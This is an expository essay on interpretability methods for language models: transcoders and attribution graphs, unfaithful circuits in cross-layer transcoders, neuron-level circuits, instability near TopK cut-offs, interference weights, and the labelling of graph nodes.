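Suppose a language model completes "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", and a researcher wants to know whether it works out "Texas" on the way. An SAE might show her that a "Texas" feature is active, but not how that feature affects later computation. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, point out that an SAE feature is typically a combination of very many neurons, each responding nonlinearly. The effect of one feature on a later one therefore depends on what else is active.

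To avoid this, they used transcoders. An SAE rebuilds a layer's activations from those same activations, whereas a transcoder reads what goes into a layer of neurons and predicts what comes out. Like an SAE, it uses a few active learned features from a large dictionary. Researchers can then make a graph in four steps:

1. They replace each layer of neurons with its transcoder. Anthropic's researchers, writing in their online journal Transformer Circuits Thread, call the result a replacement model.
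2. They run the prompt and record which features are active. Whatever a transcoder fails to predict goes into the graph as an "error node", a term that *What is the functional role of SAE errors* also uses for circuits made of SAE features.
3. For each pair of active features, they compute how much the earlier one adds to the input of the later one.
4. They delete the nodes and edges that contribute little to the answer.

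For a direct connection, the third step uses the formula

effect = z × (d · e),

where z is the strength of the earlier feature, d is the direction it writes, and e is the direction the later feature reads. The product d · e measures how far the two directions overlap. If the strength is 3 and the overlap is 0.4, the edge has a weight of 1.2. For effects that pass through an attention head, researchers hold the head's weights on each token at the values they had for this prompt. Everything between two features is then linear, so the incoming effects simply add up.

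Similar features often appear in several consecutive layers, which makes these graphs large. In an ordinary per-layer transcoder, a feature can write only to its own layer. Anthropic's researchers therefore introduced the cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads from one layer but can write to that layer and every later one, so a single feature can replace a chain of near-copies.

### A two-step circuit rewritten as one step

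Replacing a chain with one feature is a good idea if the chain only repeats the same information, but not if each layer does something new. A 2026 paper, *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, describes what happened when researchers trained cross-layer transcoders on a tiny network whose mechanism they knew, because they had set its weights by hand. The network receives four inputs, a, b, c and d, each of which is 1 or −1. It has to decide whether a differs from b and c also differs from d. The first layer has four neurons:

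e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1), g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1),

where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. If a is 1 and b is −1, for example, e is 1, and otherwise it is 0. The second layer has a single neuron,

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1),

which is 1 only if both pairs differ.

With enough pressure for sparsity, a cross-layer transcoder reproduced both layers' outputs on all 16 possible inputs without using any second-layer features. According to the researchers' blog post, it relied on eight features that read the original inputs. Four corresponded to the four combinations whose answer is yes, and wrote directly to the final output. The other four detected pairs that didn't differ.

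The four "yes" features would be enough to compute the final answer. One of them could be ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3), which equals 1 when (a, b, c, d) = (1, −1, 1, −1) and 0 otherwise. The table compares this one-step version with the original network, counting the final output as a separate node.

| | Original, two steps | Rewritten, one step |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons or features | 5 | 4 |
| Edges in the whole circuit | 13 | 20 |
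| Active neurons or features when the answer is yes | 3 | 1 |
| Edges between active nodes when the answer is yes | 7 | 5 |

The one-step version has more edges in total because each feature needs an edge from each of the four inputs. But an attribution graph covers only one prompt, so it shows one feature and five edges, which makes the wrong account look simpler. A reader would have to combine the graphs for all four "yes" inputs to see that they describe a look-up table.

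The sparsity penalty also counts only active features, not the number of features in the dictionary. A cross-layer transcoder could reproduce both layers with one feature for each of the 12 inputs in which at least one pair differs. On average, 0.75 features would be active, compared with 1.25 neurons in the original network. The transcoder that the researchers describe in detail averaged about two active features, which is more than the original network's average. The experiment therefore shows that training can find a shortcut, but not that this shortcut was the sparsest solution.

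Someone with the one-step graph could predict the network's answer to all 16 inputs but would be wrong about the effect of disabling the second layer. The graph has nothing in that layer, but the real network can't answer yes without it. A commenter on the post suggested also trying inputs other than 1 and −1. If a is 2, b is −1, and c and d are both 1, the original network outputs 1 and the one-step version outputs 0. As with Drori's pruned circuits, good performance on familiar inputs doesn't establish that the mechanism is the same.

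Other transcoders can have this problem too. Another note in Transformer Circuits Thread constructs cases where a transcoder's mechanism diverges from the model's, using a network that computes absolute values, a task that needs only two neurons per number.

### Two accounts of the MIT licence

The researchers argue that the usual penalty encourages shortcuts because it increases little when a feature writes to more layers. In many cross-layer transcoders, the penalty on an active feature depends on the length of the vector formed by joining all its output directions. If a feature writes equally strongly to nine layers, that vector is only √9 = 3 times as long as it would be for one layer. Using nine separate features instead would multiply the penalty by nine.

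If this is right, cross-layer transcoders should place too much of the computation in early layers. The researchers trained cross-layer and per-layer transcoders on GPT-2 with otherwise matching methods. The first layer of the cross-layer version often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while the per-layer version had similar numbers in every layer. They also made attribution graphs for dozens of prompts on Gemma 2 2B. With per-layer transcoders, all layers contributed about equally to the predicted word, but with a cross-layer transcoder, nearly all of the contribution came from the first two layers.

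One of these prompts was from the MIT software licence, which the model has memorised. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", the model predicts "sell". The per-layer graph has one group of features for forms of "sell" and another for present-tense verbs, which together make the prediction almost certain. The researchers concluded that the model uses general grammar and adds a small correction from memory. The cross-layer graph has no group for present-tense verbs. Its "sell" features connect mainly to early features that mark particular tokens or are nearly always active, which suggests pure memorisation.

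The verb features seem to represent something general. In a test on new text, they were active in 11 of 20 prompts containing lists of present-tense verbs and in none of 20 control prompts. Steering against these features made the model predict "selling" instead of "sell" and had a similar effect on a licence the researchers had made up, effects that a reader of the cross-layer graph would not have expected.

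The researchers acknowledge they don't know the model's real mechanism, so the cross-layer graph might still be right about this prompt. The two Gemma transcoders also came from different projects, so differences in training could explain some of the disagreement. The GPT-2 comparison is cleaner, but it shows only where the features are, not whether the graphs are wrong. The researchers think the most promising fix is to penalize each layer's outputs separately during training, but another commenter had tried this on Qwen 3 and saw little difference in how active features were spread across layers. How training penalizes extra outputs may therefore be only part of the explanation.

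### Neurons instead of learned features

Researchers adopted learned features partly because circuits made of neurons seemed much too large. Arora and colleagues argue that these circuits seemed so large mostly because of how earlier studies measured neurons. A set of weights mixes the activations of a layer's neurons before they reach the rest of the network, and earlier comparisons with SAEs used the values after this mixing. When Arora and colleagues used the activations before mixing, circuits for subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B became about 100 times smaller.

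The researchers closed the remaining gap by changing how they ranked neurons. To find a circuit, they estimate each neuron's effect on the model's preference for the right verb and keep the highest-scoring neurons. The usual method, integrated gradients, averages estimates from several passes through the network, ten in their experiments. They replaced it with RelP, which needs only one. RelP treats each nonlinear operation as multiplication by whatever factor it applied to the current input, so a function that turns 2 into 1.76 is treated as multiplication by 0.88. The approximation affects only the ranking, because they then test the chosen circuit in the original model.

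With both changes, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness, and neuron circuits were about as sparse as circuits of SAE features. The comparison favors SAEs in one respect, because their circuits could include an SAE's whole reconstruction error as a node. Circuits of the same size can still differ in how easy they are to read, and Arora and colleagues did not test people. On questions like the one about Dallas, they also found small sets of neurons that link a city to its state, and they could change the model's answer by steering those neurons.

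Whether people can read a neuron circuit depends on how easily they can label the neurons. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that roughly 90 percent of neurons have one main job, about 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. In 2023, an automated project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

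The new estimates depend on what counts as one job. During training, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone looking for a spelling pattern would count two unrelated jobs unless they recognized the abbreviation. Weak activations also make jobs harder to count. A neuron for the *Titanic* responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata says the percentage depends on how many of these weak responses one includes, and advises against treating it as precise.

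Shone and Dunlap studied what neurons add to the output as well as what makes them fire. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds "John" in two unrelated contexts, the authorship of a Gospel and the password-cracking program John the Ripper. An automated description of when the neuron fires doesn't include John, so the neuron looks simpler when judged by what it adds than by what makes it fire. They also switched neurons off and moved their outputs to other layers, and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers.

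Their figure of about 1 percent or less for unrelated concepts covers only single occasions, so a neuron that adds one concept in one sentence and an unrelated concept in another could still score well. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represent related concepts. A graph of such a fact could have readable nodes and still be very large.

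When Tigges and colleagues removed the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations on each pass through a recent Qwen model, its loss rose by only 2.9 percent. As inneratom-ai point out, this still leaves 320 of 4,096 neurons in the selected parts of each layer, for every token. SAEs often have a few dozen active features per token in a layer. An SAE therefore gives a reader fewer units to examine, but it leaves out whatever it fails to reconstruct, while the neurons are part of the model itself.

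### Features near the cut-off

Even when the SAE features are fixed, a small intervention can change which of them belong in a graph. In a TopK SAE, a feature just below the cut-off has no effect on the graph until something lifts it into the top k. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) studied how often this happens.

Suppose an SAE keeps only the two highest-scoring features, and the top three scores are 5.0, 3.0 and 2.9. An intervention in an earlier layer lowers the second score by 0.2. The usual attribution graph predicts that this feature's strength will fall from 3.0 to 2.8. It actually drops to zero, and the third feature's strength jumps from zero to 2.9, so the prediction misses most of the change.

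Li removed single features in one layer and checked which features the SAE in the next layer selected. The selection changed in 74 to 89 percent of cases across five pairs of public SAEs on small Pythia models. When it did, the features that entered or left accounted for an average of 73 to 84 percent of the total squared change in feature strength. Reducing a feature's strength by a tenth, instead of removing it, changed the selection in 19 to 25 percent of cases.

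The instability comes largely from the hard limit that guarantees a low L0. Li also tested two SAEs without this limit, in which a feature's strength falls gradually to zero. Removing one feature still often switched others on or off, but those features accounted for only 5 percent of the change.

A simple correction is to apply the predicted changes to all the scores and then select the top k again. Li calls the result a margin graph. On one pair of SAEs, Li tested how well each graph predicts what the next layer's features will do when a feature is removed. The median error was 0.739 for the usual graph and 0.121 for the margin graph, where 0 is a perfect prediction and 1 is no better than predicting no change.

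The margin graph better predicts what a reader would see in the SAE, but the usual graph was better at predicting how the intervention would change the model's choice of verb. The features that enter and leave make the change look larger in the SAE than it is in the model. Li tested the model's output on only one task and one pair of SAEs, so this trade-off may not hold elsewhere.

The cut-off also makes it harder to compare graphs from different SAEs. Li trained several SAEs on the same layers from different random starting points and translated graphs from one to another. Much of a graph disappeared when each SAE kept only its own selected features, because the missing part was on features just below the cut-off. Two graphs can therefore share few nodes even when their SAEs give similar scores.

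### Weights that connect unrelated features

An attribution graph describes one prompt. To describe a model in general, researchers would need the connections between features on every input. They can compute any two features' virtual weight, which is the overlap d · e from the formula for edges, but unrelated features overlap too.

In the colour example from the theory of superposition, red and green point to two corners of a triangle. If one layer writes red and a later layer reads green, their overlap of −0.5 creates a connection between them. Researchers call such a connection an interference weight if it is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour.

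Anthropic's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, published in Transformer Circuits Thread, looks for interference weights in a one-layer transformer with a transcoder. The model's completion of "ACETYLCHOLINE" is a clear example. The correct token after "IN" is "E", but the largest virtual weight from "IN" to any output is to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. This weight does little harm because other parts of the model outweigh it, but a reader who looked only at the largest weights would conclude that the model predicts "utions".

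Two measures distinguish such weights from useful ones. Effectiveness is how much a weight changes the model's predictions, and helpfulness is how much the loss rises when the weight is removed. A weight with negative helpfulness is harmful. Helpful and harmful weights occurred at every size, so deleting small weights wouldn't isolate the real circuits. Sorting by effectiveness worked better, moving "utions" far down the list for "IN" and putting "E" in second place.

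Large weights can also mislead when their effects cancel out. One feature responds to line breaks, but its largest positive inputs seem to come from positions in the text. Another path through the attention heads also carries position information, and the two add up to a nearly constant amount. A reader who looked only at the largest inputs might wrongly conclude that the feature tracks position.

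Deleting the least effective 70 percent of virtual weights raised the loss by only 0.01, which corresponds to a fall of about 1 percent in the typical probability of the right token. Deleting 85 percent raised the loss by 0.1, which corresponds to a fall of about 10 percent. But there were about 331 million virtual weights, one for each pair of units, while the original model has only 2.9 million parameters. Deleting 85 percent therefore still leaves about 50 million weights, 17 times the number of parameters in the original model. Each remaining weight may be easier to interpret, but nobody could read them all. The researchers suspect that a better choice of units would give a sparser model.

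### Labelling and grouping the nodes

A finished graph still needs labels, and researchers usually group features with similar roles into "supernodes". In the MIT licence graph, for example, features for "sell", "sold" and "sale" became a single node. Grouping makes a graph much easier to understand, but the final node count then depends on who does it. If one researcher puts 200 features into ten groups and another puts them into thirty, they will report different sizes for the same graph.

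Checking a label also takes work. To check the label for the group of present-tense verbs, the researchers read examples of text that activated the features, tested 40 generated prompts, steered the features and wrote an imitation licence. Anthropic's researchers said when they introduced attribution graphs in 2025 that understanding one took a few hours, even for a prompt of a few dozen words. They also said the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they had tried.

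Other groups have since built their own tools for making these graphs. According to Neuronpedia, these groups have studied models such as Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B and reproduced many of the original findings. This is good evidence that specialists can use the method on other models, but weaker evidence that different readers would reach the same explanation from a graph, because people replicating a finding already know what they are looking for.

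As with the weight-sparse circuits, the people who interpreted the graphs described here were interpretability researchers, and most of them had made the graphs themselves. Researchers could test other people by showing them graphs of different sizes for the same prompt and asking what the model will do if "Texas" is changed to "California". They would need to compare the answers with the model's real response, because a short graph that skips the intermediate step might be the easiest to read and still lead people to the wrong answer.

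AI systems can take over some of the labelling. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search to choose neurons, based on automated descriptions, passages that activated the neurons and readouts of what the neurons add to the output. The chosen neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search did, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in modified models. Both results are useful without anyone having to understand a complete graph. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team has also shifted substantially, from breaking models down into interpretable parts towards work that could help with safety within about 18 months.
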